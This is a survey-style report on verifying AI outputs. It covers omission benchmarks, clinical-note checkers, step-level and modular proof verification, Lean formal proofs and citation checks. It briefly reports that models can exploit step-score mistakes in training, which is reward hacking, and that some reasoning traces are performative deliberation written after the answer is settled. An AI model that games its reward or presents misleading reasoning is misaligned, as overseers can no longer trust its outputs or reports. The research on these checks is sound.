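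Other fields need different standards for omissions. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of omissions in medical answers, rates harm from 0 to 4 and reports scores for GPT-5.2 across that whole range, depending on the scenario. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts evaluated AI answers to scholarly questions, and all ten raised the issue of incomplete answers without prompting. They identified omissions such as partial definitions, missing references and timelines that lacked a required event.

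### Measuring recall

An early measure of recall for long answers avoids the problem of writing a list. Wei and colleagues introduced it in 2024 with SAFE, their fact-checking system. The evaluator chooses a number K of true claims that counts as enough. If an answer has S supported claims and factual precision P, then

recall at K = min(S ÷ K, 1)

F1 at K = 2 × P × (recall at K) ÷ (P + recall at K)

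The choice of K can decide which of two answers is better:

| Answer | Supported claims | F1 at K = 10 | F1 at K = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Long | 30 of 40 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

*FactAlign* (2024) uses K = 100 and, like SAFE, adds to each prompt a request for as many details and examples as possible. With that K, the tarvolin summary, which has seven supported claims, would score 0.13. The measure, like FActScore, counts every true claim equally, so mentioning the deaths would raise S by one, the same as mentioning that Basel is in Switzerland.

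*Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* criticizes K for being hard to choose and for not identifying the missing facts. Its alternative compares the answer with a collection of documents that should contain everything important, and measures the share of relevant statements that the answer covers. The researchers tested three ways of doing this:

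- **Entailment.** A model splits the answer and the documents into atomic statements, discards the irrelevant ones, and tests whether the answer's statements imply each of the others.
- **Questions.** A model writes questions about the content, answers them from each text, and compares the answers.
- **Single prompt.** A model reads everything at once and lists the statements that the answer covers and those that it lacks.

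When the researchers checked 50 results by hand, the entailment method was fully correct on 48%, the question method on 66% and the single prompt on 88%. The entailment method judges statements without their context and compares almost every pair, which takes 55,800 comparisons for 40 statements in the answer and 200 in the documents. The single prompt needs far less computation, but its accuracy depended more on the choice of model.

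Measured recall also depends on the method. For the same answers by gpt-oss-120b, an open model from 2025, average recall was 0.71 with questions and 0.83 with the single prompt. An answer also loses points for leaving out a false statement that appears in the documents.

### Why models miss what is missing

Models can overlook missing text even when they have the complete original to compare against. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models a document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, then asked for the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to software code. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average F1 score, 71.2%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 69.6%. No model scored above 40% on code.

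Finding added lines was much easier. Three of the models scored about 99.5% when the researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter into poems, and at least 86% when they inserted them into code. Fu and colleagues suspect that the attention mechanism, which relates each token to other tokens, makes omissions harder to find because a gap contains no token to attend to. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by 35.7% on average, which supports this explanation, but a verifier can't insert placeholders without already knowing where the gaps are. The models tested are old. File-comparison software would find every missing line in these tests, but it can't compare a conversation with a summary in different words.

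### Omissions in clinical notes

Clinical notes are a harder and more realistic test. AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note, and developers often use another model to check the draft against the transcript. In August 2026, Fox and colleagues published a study of whether such verifiers can find omissions. They did the study at Composo, where they build commercial AI evaluation tools. One of the verifiers came from their own product, and they designed the method they recommend. They released the benchmark, the prompts and nearly all the verdicts.

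They needed notes with a known omission, and couldn't assume that doctors' own notes were complete. A model audited 98 of the doctors' notes and judged that all of them differed materially from their transcripts. They therefore had a model list the facts in each transcript, used other model calls to check the list, and repaired the notes to match. They made 500 pairs from the repaired notes, each with a clean note and a copy containing one error. The copy lacked a fact in 298 pairs and had an added or altered fact in the other 202. The consultations were simulated or scripted.

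Even removing a fact was difficult, because clinical notes repeat information. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, only 71 passed verification.

The researchers first tried eight versions of a holistic check, varying whether the verifier looked only for unsupported content or also for missing content, whether it gave a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether it ran once or eight times. For each, they measured *paired discrimination*, the share of pairs in which the flawed note scored below the clean one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would score 0.50. The eight versions scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

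In practice, a verifier sees one note and has no clean copy to compare it with. Without that copy, the version with the best paired score caught 8.3% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.5% of clean ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Some versions caught about 40%, but they also flagged about a third of the clean notes.

Changing the prompt didn't solve the problem. Composo's verifier had the instruction "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting it changed paired discrimination from 0.52 to 0.51, and replacing it with an instruction to report important omissions raised the score only to 0.56. An automatic optimizer then rewrote the best version's prompt, but the gain on new notes was 0.004.

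These verifiers used a GPT model with reasoning turned off. Turning it on raised a simple prompt's score from 0.57 to 0.67 on a subset of the pairs, but the gap between omissions and other errors grew. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a similar gap, although with one prompt it caught about 20% of notes with omissions at a 2% false alarm rate.

### Turning absences into questions about presence

Detection improved when the verifier no longer had to answer an open question about what was missing. The recommended method has four steps:

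1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. It finds about 39 on average.
2. Another model call removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. The verifier looks for each remaining fact in the note and returns a separate verdict on it.
4. The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

An alternative does similar work in one call. Its prompt, which came from an earlier run of the optimizer, tells the model to list the transcript's facts and then check each one. The prompt did poorly until the researchers let the model reason at length before answering. They ran it three times per note and flagged a note if at least two runs scored it below 10 out of 10.

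| Method | Paired discrimination, omissions | Paired discrimination, added or altered content | Notes with omissions caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best holistic check | 0.63 | 0.94 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate fact checks | 0.80 | 0.66 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single listing prompt | 0.67 | 0.98 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The list of facts accounts for only part of the improvement. On the same subset of pairs, giving a holistic verifier this list raised its paired discrimination on omissions from 0.57 to 0.63, while a method that returned a separate verdict on each fact reached 0.79. Having the list therefore accounted for 0.06 of the 0.22 gain, and the rest came from making each fact a unit of verification.

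The aggregation rule also affected how many omissions were caught. Averaging hid the missing fact, as it hides false claims in long reports. Clean notes covered 95.3% of the facts on average, and notes with omissions covered 92.9%. With the same verdicts and false alarm rate, a cut-off on the share of facts covered caught 7.6% of notes with omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%.

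Separate fact checks cost about 45 cents per note, compared with 5 cents for the single prompt, but each flag identifies the missing fact. The single prompt returns only a score, so someone has to reread the note to find the problem. Separate fact checks are also poor at detecting invented content, because adding a falsehood to a note doesn't remove any of the facts on the list. A system that uses them still needs another verifier to check the claims in the note.

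Both methods fail when a note leaves out the main statement of a fact but repeats the fact elsewhere. For example, an allergy might be missing from the history but still appear in the reasoning behind the treatment plan. A doctor who reads the whole note can find it there, so the verifier is arguably right not to flag it, but a doctor who looks only at the history will miss it. Separate checks caught none of the 57 omissions of this kind, and the single prompt caught four, about as many as its false alarm rate would produce. In 55 of 61 such cases in the full benchmark, the remaining statement was under a different heading. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, but they have not tested this.

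The thresholds also failed on real notes. In a set of 261 notes from three commercial scribes, separate checks caught 52% of the notes that had a verified omission, with 22% false alarms. The single prompt caught 85%, with 44% false alarms. After the researchers chose a new cut-off for the single prompt, it caught 32%, with 5% false alarms. The best holistic check caught 30%, with 10% false alarms. Some of the false alarms may be real omissions that the earlier audit of these notes missed.

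### Comparison with physicians

Fox and colleagues didn't measure how many omissions physicians find in the same notes, but they cite a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught between a quarter and a third of planted omissions. The two repaired methods caught about the same share, but on a different task. The physicians caught a similar share of factual errors, so unlike the models, they weren't particularly weak at finding omissions. Fox and colleagues also cite a study by Bedi and colleagues in which clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions.

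A physician judged ten notes on which separate fact checks and the best holistic check disagreed, without knowing which method had given which verdict. The physician sided with the separate checks all ten times. The sample is small, and the physician was one of the study's authors.

The same physician also regraded ten facts whose absence had triggered a flag. All ten were clinically important, but the physician called only one critical at first, and six after reconsidering the context. The false alarm rate therefore depends heavily on what counts as critical. No clinician outside the research team has checked the verdicts on the benchmark's notes.

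### Judging a candidate and thinking of one

Chen and colleagues found a similar weakness outside medicine. They took answer keys that listed the words with a particular meaning, added two wrong words or removed two right ones, and asked models which words to remove and which to add. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 caught 71% and 86% of the wrong words, but recovered only 10% and 15% of the missing ones. The 72-billion-parameter version recovered 38%, but it also proposed an average of more than five additions to keys that needed none. A few of these may have been real synonyms that the reference dictionary lacked.

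To rule out that problem, the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.1 and a simpler task. The model saw 15 words, a rule such as "contains a double letter", and a proposed list of the words that fit. It caught 94% of wrong entries and 64% of missing ones. But it also proposed removing words from 64% of the correct lists and adding words to 54% of them. The detection rate exceeded the false alarm rate by 30 percentage points for wrong entries and by 9 for missing ones, and the 9-point difference could be due to chance.

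A reviewer who can only challenge the entries already in a list can remove the wrong ones but can't add the missing ones, even over several rounds of review. Asking for the list repeatedly also leaves omissions. When models wrote each list ten times and the researchers merged the results, the merged lists contained at most 55% of the correct entries on average.

The difficulty mostly disappears when a short rule determines the list. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.1's F1 score for listing the words that fit a rule rose from 0.67 to 0.98, about as high as its score for judging words one at a time. Even a 3-billion-parameter model could write the rule as a short program that found nearly all the matching words. A program can likewise search the trial's database for every patient who died, but no short rule defines everything a doctor should know about tarvolin.

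### When no source lists what matters

In the clinical study, the transcript contains everything that the note could have left out. Many questions have no such source, so someone has to decide what a good answer must include.

Roy drew up a list of requirements for each of 157 tasks from the question alone, before any model answered. Most tasks were practical questions about subjects such as computer security. The lists had 743 items, 348 of them critical. Three models then answered each question in English, Bengali and a mixture of the two. Critical omissions were close to zero in every language, but two small open models gave worse answers in Bengali because more of the required content was wrong or insufficient.

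One question asked what to do when files suddenly have strange extensions and won't open. In English, Qwen3.5-9B correctly advised disconnecting the computer and leaving the files alone. In Bengali, it didn't mention disconnecting, and it recommended removing the virus and restoring the system, which can destroy evidence. An omission count would flag only the missing advice to disconnect. A verdict on a required item therefore has to distinguish "missing" from "present but wrong".

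Other texts on the same subject can suggest what an output should include. Wang and colleagues compare a news article with similar articles from the preceding days and have a model infer what the article leaves out and why. Adding this method to existing misinformation detectors improved their F1 scores by an average of 5.4%. But the comparison can't reveal a fact that all the other articles also omit.

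Whoever writes the list should preferably do so before reading the output. A model that left the deaths out of its summary may also leave them out of a list of requirements. A second list helps catch missing facts. When Fox and colleagues had a model list the facts in 30 consultations that already had human-written lists, it found 13 important facts that people had missed, mostly safety advice and symptoms the patient didn't have. It also listed about 42 facts per consultation, compared with 24 in the human lists, so someone still had to decide which ones a note needed. A fact missing from both lists will not get a verdict.

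## Steps, chunks and modules in long reasoning and proofs

Small units should suit reasoning better than factual text, provided the verifier knows what each step may rely on. When a proof omits something, a later step usually no longer follows from the earlier ones, while an omission from a factual report may leave no sign in the text. A proof is also valid if every step is valid, but a report can mislead even if all its claims are true.

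### Checking the answer or the steps

*Outcome checking* gives one verdict on a whole solution, usually by testing its final answer. *Process checking* gives a verdict on each step. Suppose a pupil simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes and gets 1/4. The answer is right, so an outcome check passes the solution. A process check rejects the step because crossing out shared digits gives the wrong answer for most other fractions.

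Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, define the two kinds of score as

outcome score = R(problem, steps 1 to n)

score for step i = R(problem, steps 1 to i − 1, step i)

In the second formula, the unit of verification is a single step, but the verifier also reads the problem and everything written before that step.

Saldivar and Slivinski (2026) recount in *Theoria* that step verdicts became popular after Lightman and colleagues showed in 2023 that feedback on each step worked better than feedback on outcomes for mathematical reasoning. Later results are more mixed. According to Liu and colleagues, step scores are often better for choosing among candidate solutions, if reliable step labels exist. Outcome scores can work better as rewards in reinforcement learning, because step scores are noisier and a model can learn to exploit their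 mistakes.

Some step labels record whether the step is correct, and others estimate how likely the solution is to reach the right answer from there. A correct step gets a low estimate if the model rarely reaches the right answer from it, and a wrong step can get a fairly high one if the model usually notices the mistake and recovers.

### Where a step ends

In practice, a step is often the text between two line breaks, which may not be a logical unit. Some researchers merge neighbouring steps or use the model's confidence to choose where to split the text.

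Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, tested whether a verifier needs to check after every line break. In their experiments, the verifier guides a second model, the generator, while it writes. The interval g is the number of steps between checks, and each cycle has three parts:

1. The verifier scores all the partial solutions and keeps the best B₁.
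2. The generator extends each of these by g − 1 steps.
3. The generator writes B₂ alternative next steps for each, and the cycle repeats.

With g = 1, the verifier scores every step. If g equals the length of the solution, it scores only finished solutions. For a solution of L steps,

number of scores ≈ B₁ × B₂ × L ÷ g

If B₁ and B₂ are both 4 and the solution has 60 steps, the verifier returns 960 scores at g = 1 and 320 at g = 3.

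Random typing shows why frequent checks can help. Typing a given three-letter word by hitting random letters takes 78 attempts on average if a perfect verifier checks each letter, but 17,576 if it checks only whole words. Real generators are much better than random, though, and real verifiers are imperfect. One verifier's score changed by less than 1% of its range over two steps more than half the time, which means many of its checks added little.

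The best interval between checks depended on the generator, the verifier and the amount of computation. On 500 mathematics problems, the strongest generator, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, reached about 88% accuracy when the verifier checked every third step. Checking every step took four times as much computation and reached about 87.5%. The weaker Llama-3.2-3B did best with a check after every step. Frequent checks were safer when computation was scarce. When it was plentiful, a large verifier that checked every second step beat a small one that checked every step.

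These models are small and date from 2024 or earlier. The experiments also measured how often the search found the right answer rather than how many errors the verifier caught. Still, the experiments show that line breaks are convenient for the programmer but not inherently the right way to divide an output for verification.

### Steps that the answer did not depend on

People often read a model's steps to learn how it reached its answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared when nine open models seemed to settle on an answer with when they wrote it down. At each step, the researchers used the model's activations to estimate the probability it gave to the correct answer. They counted the model as committed once that probability passed 0.3.

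On average, this signal matched the written text on 61.9% of steps. Of the mismatches, 58.0% came after the signal had settled, while the model kept writing what looked like deliberation. Replacing the text of such steps hardly changed final-answer accuracy.

The measure is crude because it compares only timing, so a model that works out a result shortly before stating it counts as mismatched. Agreement also ranged from 4% to 92% depending on the model and task. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that the model made its decision at the step where it appears, even if the step is correct.

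A right answer doesn't guarantee valid steps. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on computer-generated school problems, for which a program can check whether each step uses defined quantities, uses the right ones, and gets the arithmetic right. They then tested the models on problems that needed more operations than any in training. On the hardest of these, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid steps.

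More than half of those invalid solutions passed the checks on syntax and arithmetic and failed only because they used the wrong quantities. In one problem, a salt marsh has 21 manatees, each with 21 salivary glands. A solution that adds the number of manatees when it should add the number of glands per manatee still gets the right total, so a verifier that only redoes the sum will pass it.

A model can answer correctly even when its steps are nonsense. When the researchers trained a model on steps copied from unrelated problems, it still answered 82% of problems of familiar length correctly, though none of its step-by-step solutions were valid. It did well mainly on short problems, and with 124 million parameters it is tiny by current standards, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

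These findings matter most to someone who reads the steps as a record of the model's thinking. They matter less to someone reading a proof, who relies on the written argument regardless of how the model found it.

### Whole proof first, then halves

A proof problem usually states the conclusion in advance, so checking the last line is useless and the verifier has to judge the argument. The main difficulty is that the verifier often misses an error on a single reading.

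Suppose a verifier detects a certain flaw 30% of the time. If it checks the proof seven times independently, it will reject the proof 13% of the time under majority vote, but 92% of the time if a single rejection is enough. The single-rejection rule also causes more false alarms, as does the all-must-pass rule for claims.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, use the rule that one objection is enough. In their tests, majority voting made almost no difference, while this rule kept improving the results as the number of readings grew. Their best version, *progressive pessimistic verification*, also changes the unit as it goes:

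1. The verifier checks the whole proof.
2. If it finds no error, a program divides the proof in half, and the verifier examines each half closely.
3. If it still finds no error, the program divides the halves again, down to a minimum size.

If a check finds an error, the process stops and the proof fails. An obvious mistake therefore takes only one check to catch, and only proofs that survive get the close reading, which takes more compute. With n rounds there are at most 2ⁿ − 1 checks, so the three rounds in the main experiments need at most seven.

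The table shows the results for GPT-5-mini on 300 solutions to olympiad-level problems. Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the first two rows.

| | One reading | Progressive |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed proofs rejected | about 68% | 84.2% |
| Correct proofs accepted | 92.3% | 85.7% |
| Balanced F1 | 0.780 | 0.849 |

The false alarm rate almost doubled, from 7.7% to 14.3%, but some of these alarms were justified. The researchers reviewed 20 of them by hand and found that ten pointed to critical errors the human graders had missed, six concerned minor errors and four were baseless. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller open model, 18 of 20 were baseless. Rejecting a proof because of a single objection makes sense only if the verifier's objections are usually sound.

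### Modules that state their premises

Splitting a proof by line count can separate a conclusion from the assumption it needs. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, instead split the proof according to the structure of its argument. A model rewrites it in ordinary language as a set of *modules*, each with its premises, its conclusion and the argument between them. Stating the premises makes a module understandable on its own, as decontextualization does for a claim.

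Here is a short proof in this form, showing that n² − 1 is divisible by 8 for every odd number n:

| Module | Premises | Conclusion | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemma | a is even | a(a + 2) is divisible by 8 | Of two consecutive even numbers, one is divisible by 4 and the other by 2. |
| Theorem | n is odd | n² − 1 is divisible by 8 | n² − 1 = (n − 1)(n + 1). The first factor is even and the second is larger by 2, so the lemma applies. |

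The verifier checks the lemma first. When it checks the theorem, it takes the lemma's conclusion as given and doesn't reread the lemma's argument. But it must check that the theorem's argument establishes the lemma's premise before using the lemma. If the theorem's argument omitted the fact that n − 1 is even, the theorem would fail the check even though the lemma is correct.

Two structures connect the modules. The *dependency graph* has an arrow from each module to every module whose conclusion it uses. It can't contain a loop, because that would make the argument circular. The second structure is a tree that records which assumptions each module inherits. For example, if a section begins "let S be a vector space", every lemma in that section can use S without introducing it again.

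Barkallah and colleagues give an example from a solution to an olympiad problem. An earlier result shows that a set S can't contain both d and −d. A later lemma uses this result as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in S have the same sign. That doesn't follow, since the set containing 1 and −2 satisfies the first condition but not the second. In a long proof the two statements may be pages apart. The module puts the earlier result next to the argument that misuses it, and the verifier caught the error.

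### How much the verifier has to read

Models tend to do worse as their input gets longer. Barkallah and colleagues prove that checking by module can keep every input short, however long the proof is. Let n be the number of modules. Suppose that no module's premises, conclusion or argument is longer than L characters, and that no module inherits assumptions from more than D levels above it. To check one module, the verifier needs three things:

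- the module itself, with a length of about L
- the inherited assumptions, at most D × L
- the premises and conclusions of the modules it uses, at most about L × L, because naming each of those modules takes at least one character of the argument

The total is at most a constant times

L × (L + D + 1)

which doesn't include n. A proof with ten times as many modules therefore needs ten times as many calls, but none of the calls gets longer. A verifier that reads the whole proof at once needs an input that grows with the proof.

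The theorem limits how much the verifier reads in each call, but it doesn't show that the verdicts are right. It also assumes that the proof can be split into small modules. Putting an entire difficult proof into one enormous module would gain nothing. On a set of 200 solutions to competition problems, however, the length of the calls didn't grow with the length of the proof.

### What the rewriting adds

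The complete method has four stages:

1. A model rewrites the proof as modules. Its instructions forbid it to repair or strengthen the argument, and a further check compares the modules with the original.
2. The verifier checks each module and describes any error.
3. Another call to the model, the *calibrator*, reviews these objections and decides which ones count.
4. The process can run several times, and an error found in any run counts.

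The third stage lets the user choose how strict to be. A mathematician about to publish may want to hear about every ambiguity, while someone testing whether a proof works may not.

The researchers tested which parts of this method mattered by removing or replacing them, using GPT-5.4 mini on the 200 competition solutions. They compared each version with a *direct check*, in which the model reads the solution once and lists the wrong steps.

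| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Full method | Best combination of precision and recall |
| No comparison of the modules with the original | Slightly worse than the full method, at about three quarters of the cost |
| One call reads all the modules together | Worse than the full method, better than the direct check |
| The calibrator accepts every objection | Worse than the direct check |
| Original steps judged one at a time, with the whole solution in view | About 56 calls to match the recall of one direct check |
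| Original steps judged one at a time, with only the problem in view | Worst |

The solutions had about as many original steps (9.3) as modules (9.9), so the number of pieces doesn't explain the difference. Rewriting the proof helped even when a single call then read all of it, while splitting the original text and checking each piece didn't help. The gain therefore seems to come largely from making premises explicit.

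The result in the last row is partly due to the scoring. The benchmark counts a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier error, and a verifier given only that step can't detect the earlier error.

In one test on research mathematics, the researchers used 100 papers whose authors had later corrected an error. Both methods missed roughly 40% of these errors after eight runs, though checking by module found more of them and raised fewer false alarms.

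Another test used 16 AI-written proofs of research problems, 13 of them flawed, in which expert referees had found 24 errors. In a single run with GPT-5.5, checking by module had a recall of 0.66 and a precision of 0.77, compared with 0.54 and 0.76 for the direct check. More runs raised the recall of checking by module to 0.71 but hardly improved the direct check. The set is small, so the single-run difference in recall amounts to about three errors. GPT-5.5 also judged whether each objection matched one from the referees.

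### Strict checks that reject valid proofs

Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, requires the verifier, an AI agent, to write out each step in full detail and sort everything the step uses into statements from the proof, results from the literature and trivial background facts. For every result from the literature, the verifier must give a proof or a precise source and confirm that the result applies.

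Each step starts as "open". It becomes "verified" when the detailed version is complete, or "flawed" if the agent can point to a specific error, which it must then confirm. The agent accepts a proof only when every step is verified, and rejects it after five consecutive attempts without progress.

Sun tested this agent on 21 research-level proofs written by AI systems. A method got credit for rejecting a flawed proof only if it also identified a step that was wrong. The table shows averages over three runs.

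| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Flawed proofs rejected (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 7.3 | 8 |
| Codex 5.4, sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 |
| Strict step-level agent, with Codex 5.4 | 8 | 10 |

The agent caught every flawed proof. One of them had fooled all the other methods by presenting incorrect mathematics in a rigorous-looking form.

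The agent also rejected three valid proofs because they relied on conventions that specialists leave unstated. One proof treats a certain group as linear, meaning that matrices can represent it. Researchers in that field take this for granted, but the general definition doesn't guarantee it. The other two proofs divide by the diagonal entries of a matrix. These entries normally aren't zero in such problems, but the stated conditions allow them to be. The agent accepted the first proof when Sun supplied the original problem's conditions and a reference solution.

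The evidence for the elaborate procedure is weak. Plain sentence-by-sentence checking also judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly. The elaborate procedure caught one more flawed proof but raised one more false alarm. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 correctly with a prompt that asked it to find any flaws or nontrivial gaps. Sun suspects that Gemini's training data included public discussion of these problems, which is plausible but unproven.

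### Step-level and holistic judges make different mistakes

Saldivar and Slivinski built Theoria, a system that checks steps by what they change. It keeps a written list of everything established so far. Each step alters the list and must give one justification for the alteration: a citation, a computation or a fact stated in the problem. A step passes only if

changes made by the step ⊆ changes that its justification allows

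For example, a solution might go from "ax = ay" to "x = y" and label the step a computation. The step is valid only if a isn't zero, so it fails unless the list already includes that condition. In ordinary prose, a reader could easily overlook the missing condition.

Saldivar and Slivinski predicted that this format would help most with hidden premises and invented citations. They expected no advantage on wrong arithmetic, which is just as easy to see in prose. To test this, they planted one error in each of 95 proofs and had GPT-5.5 check the proofs in both formats, with web search.

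| Planted error | Proofs | Caught by Theoria | Caught by a holistic judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 32 | 29 | 20 |
| Invented citation | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Wrong arithmetic | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Circular reasoning | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Misapplied theorem | 14 | 13 | 13 |

The results fit the prediction, and nearly all of the advantage came from hidden premises.

Theoria had no such lead on a model's own answers, without planted errors. It accepted 105 of 185 answers to expert-level questions, and 96 of those matched the answer key. When Claude Opus and Codex each judged whole answers, 97 and 98 of their respective 105 most confident choices matched the key.

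But the judges were wrong about different questions. At least one of the three accepted a wrong answer on 15 questions, but all three did so on only two. Of the 77 answers that both Theoria and Opus accepted, 74 (96%) were right. Acceptance by both was therefore stronger evidence that an answer was right than acceptance by either one alone, although requiring both left more answers undecided.

It isn't clear how much of this benefit comes from checking steps. Theoria shared only two errors with Opus, but it shared four with Codex, and the two holistic judges also shared four with each other, so a second holistic judge might add nearly as much as Theoria.

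Some errors escape even a perfect check of every step. Theoria's first list might have "at least" where the problem has "at most", and every later step could still be valid. A word's meaning might also shift gradually over a long argument without the change showing in any single step. Theoria's separate judge compares the first list with the problem, but it can miss a subtle misreading. Such a misreading can also go undetected when a computer checks the logic perfectly.

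### Proofs checked by computer

In a *formal proof*, every definition and inference is written in a programming language such as Lean. A program called the *kernel* accepts or rejects each inference by fixed rules. A proof can contain millions of tiny inferences, but the kernel doesn't have to interpret anything and its accuracy doesn't drop over a long proof, so false alarms don't accumulate as they do with a fallible verifier.

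Large formal proofs are modular too. A 2026 Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, described by Anthropic, contains 29,511 theorems. The unit of work was a "card" containing one theorem's statement and proof, and a shared dependency graph connected the cards.

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis states that all zeros of the Riemann zeta function have a real part of ½, except the trivial zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

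In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day on four grounds:

1. **The statement is correct.** It comes from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
3. **The code proves that statement.** Members of the community put the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.
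4. **The proof is valid.** Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers accepted it.

The checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof that can't run code, so nothing malicious in the source files could interfere. Two of the checkers have formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

The checks were also fast. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent kernel checked the full exported proof in less than half an hour. Rubinstein (2026) ran the same kernel separately and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it checked 1,484,729 declarations and found no errors.

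Both mathematicians also confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Otherwise, it could have assumed its own conclusion as an extra axiom. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a guide for people who think they have proved something in Lean, includes the same check, along with a check that the build compiles the file containing the main theorem. A project can build without errors even if that file is left out.

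The kernel can't do the first of the four checks, because it has no access to what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Suppose a mistake limited the formal statement to zeros with a real part greater than 1. The zeta function has no such zeros, so the statement would be true and easy to prove, and every checker would accept the proof even though it had no bearing on the Riemann hypothesis.

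People therefore still have to read the statement and the definitions it depends on, but these are far shorter than the proof. In this case they also predated the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had already presented a formal statement of the hypothesis, so nobody could have shaped the wording to suit the proof.

A formal check doesn't explain why the theorem is true. Rubinstein began a guide for human readers, written with the help of AI models. By 22 November the draft had 265 pages, but its account of the main inequality still depended on thirteen hypotheses that the draft didn't fully prove.

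## Checking research reports

The research reports in this section come from search agents, which are models that run many searches and write up what they find. A kernel can't check such a report because the report's premises are spread across a whole literature. One page is usually enough to check a claim in a biography, such as a date of birth, but a sentence in a report may combine findings from several papers, cite a source that doesn't support it, or express a judgment about which finding matters most.

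Huang and colleagues, who built the DeepFact benchmark, give an example from a report on scheduling construction projects. The report calls reinforcement learning "the most promising approach" for unpredictable conditions, a conclusion that rests on a long comparison with two other methods. To check it, an expert had to consult recent surveys of the field, which described reinforcement learning as promising but didn't show that it was the best method. The expert therefore marked the sentence inconclusive.

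Verifiers of research reports compare each claim with its cited source, check it against all the evidence they can find, or score the whole report on a rubric.

### Comparing a claim with its citation

For *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025), Fan, Niu and colleagues collected 100 reports from each of four commercial systems. A model extracted the claims and paired each one with every source cited for it. A judge model gave each pair a score of 1 for full support, 0 for partial support or −1 for none. The last two columns of the table follow from the average scores, since the average equals the share with full support minus the share with none.

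| System | Claim–source pairs per report | Full support | Partial support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 109 | 71% | 7% | 22% |
| Qwen | 117 | 69% | 17% | 14% |
| Perplexity | 25 | 56% | 30% | 14% |
| Gemini | 78 | 55% | 36% | 9% |

OpenAI's system had the most citations with full support and also the most with none, which a single percentage would not show. The scores are too rough for assessing a single report, because the judge's average for a report differed from the average from three experts by 0.29, while the best and worst systems were 0.13 apart.

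Judging each source separately also works against synthesis. If a claim needs two papers to establish it, each paper alone gives only partial support. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) avoids this by measuring two things:

citation precision = citations that at least partly support their claim ÷ all citations

citation recall = claims that their citations fully support ÷ all claims

Suppose a claim has three citations, two of which together prove it while the third is irrelevant. Citation precision is two thirds and citation recall is 100%.

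Other benchmarks give different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's system to 94% for Claude with search. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) evaluated 14 models and found that their links consistently worked and led to relevant pages, but the pages often didn't support the claims. Accuracy fell further when the models searched more deeply, even though the links still worked and were as relevant as before. A reader who only checks that a few links lead to relevant pages will therefore learn little about whether the claims are supported.

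Newer models still misdescribe their sources. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) gave six systems a set of papers and asked about earlier work on a research question. Independent checks rejected 26 of 38 claims that a paper closely matched the question. When the systems checked their own claims, they rejected 21 of those 26 and kept nine of the 12 correct ones, so even a model rechecking its own claims against the source can catch many of these errors.

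### When the citation is good and the claim is doubtful

A citation check can't assess uncited claims, which include many of a report's conclusions. It also doesn't test whether the source is reliable. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) scores the suitability of a source separately from how faithfully the answer represents it. An answer can faithfully represent a source that gets the lowest mark for suitability, or attribute a fabricated claim to an authoritative one. In one case, a Perplexity model cited a commercial probiotics blog as medical evidence on whether probiotics prevent illness after swimming in dirty water.

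A respectable source can also be out of date. Huang and colleagues discuss the claim that ADHD medication doesn't raise the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. A large 2011 study supports it, but more recent studies with longer follow-up report a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. A verifier that checks only the 2011 study will accept the claim and miss the newer evidence.

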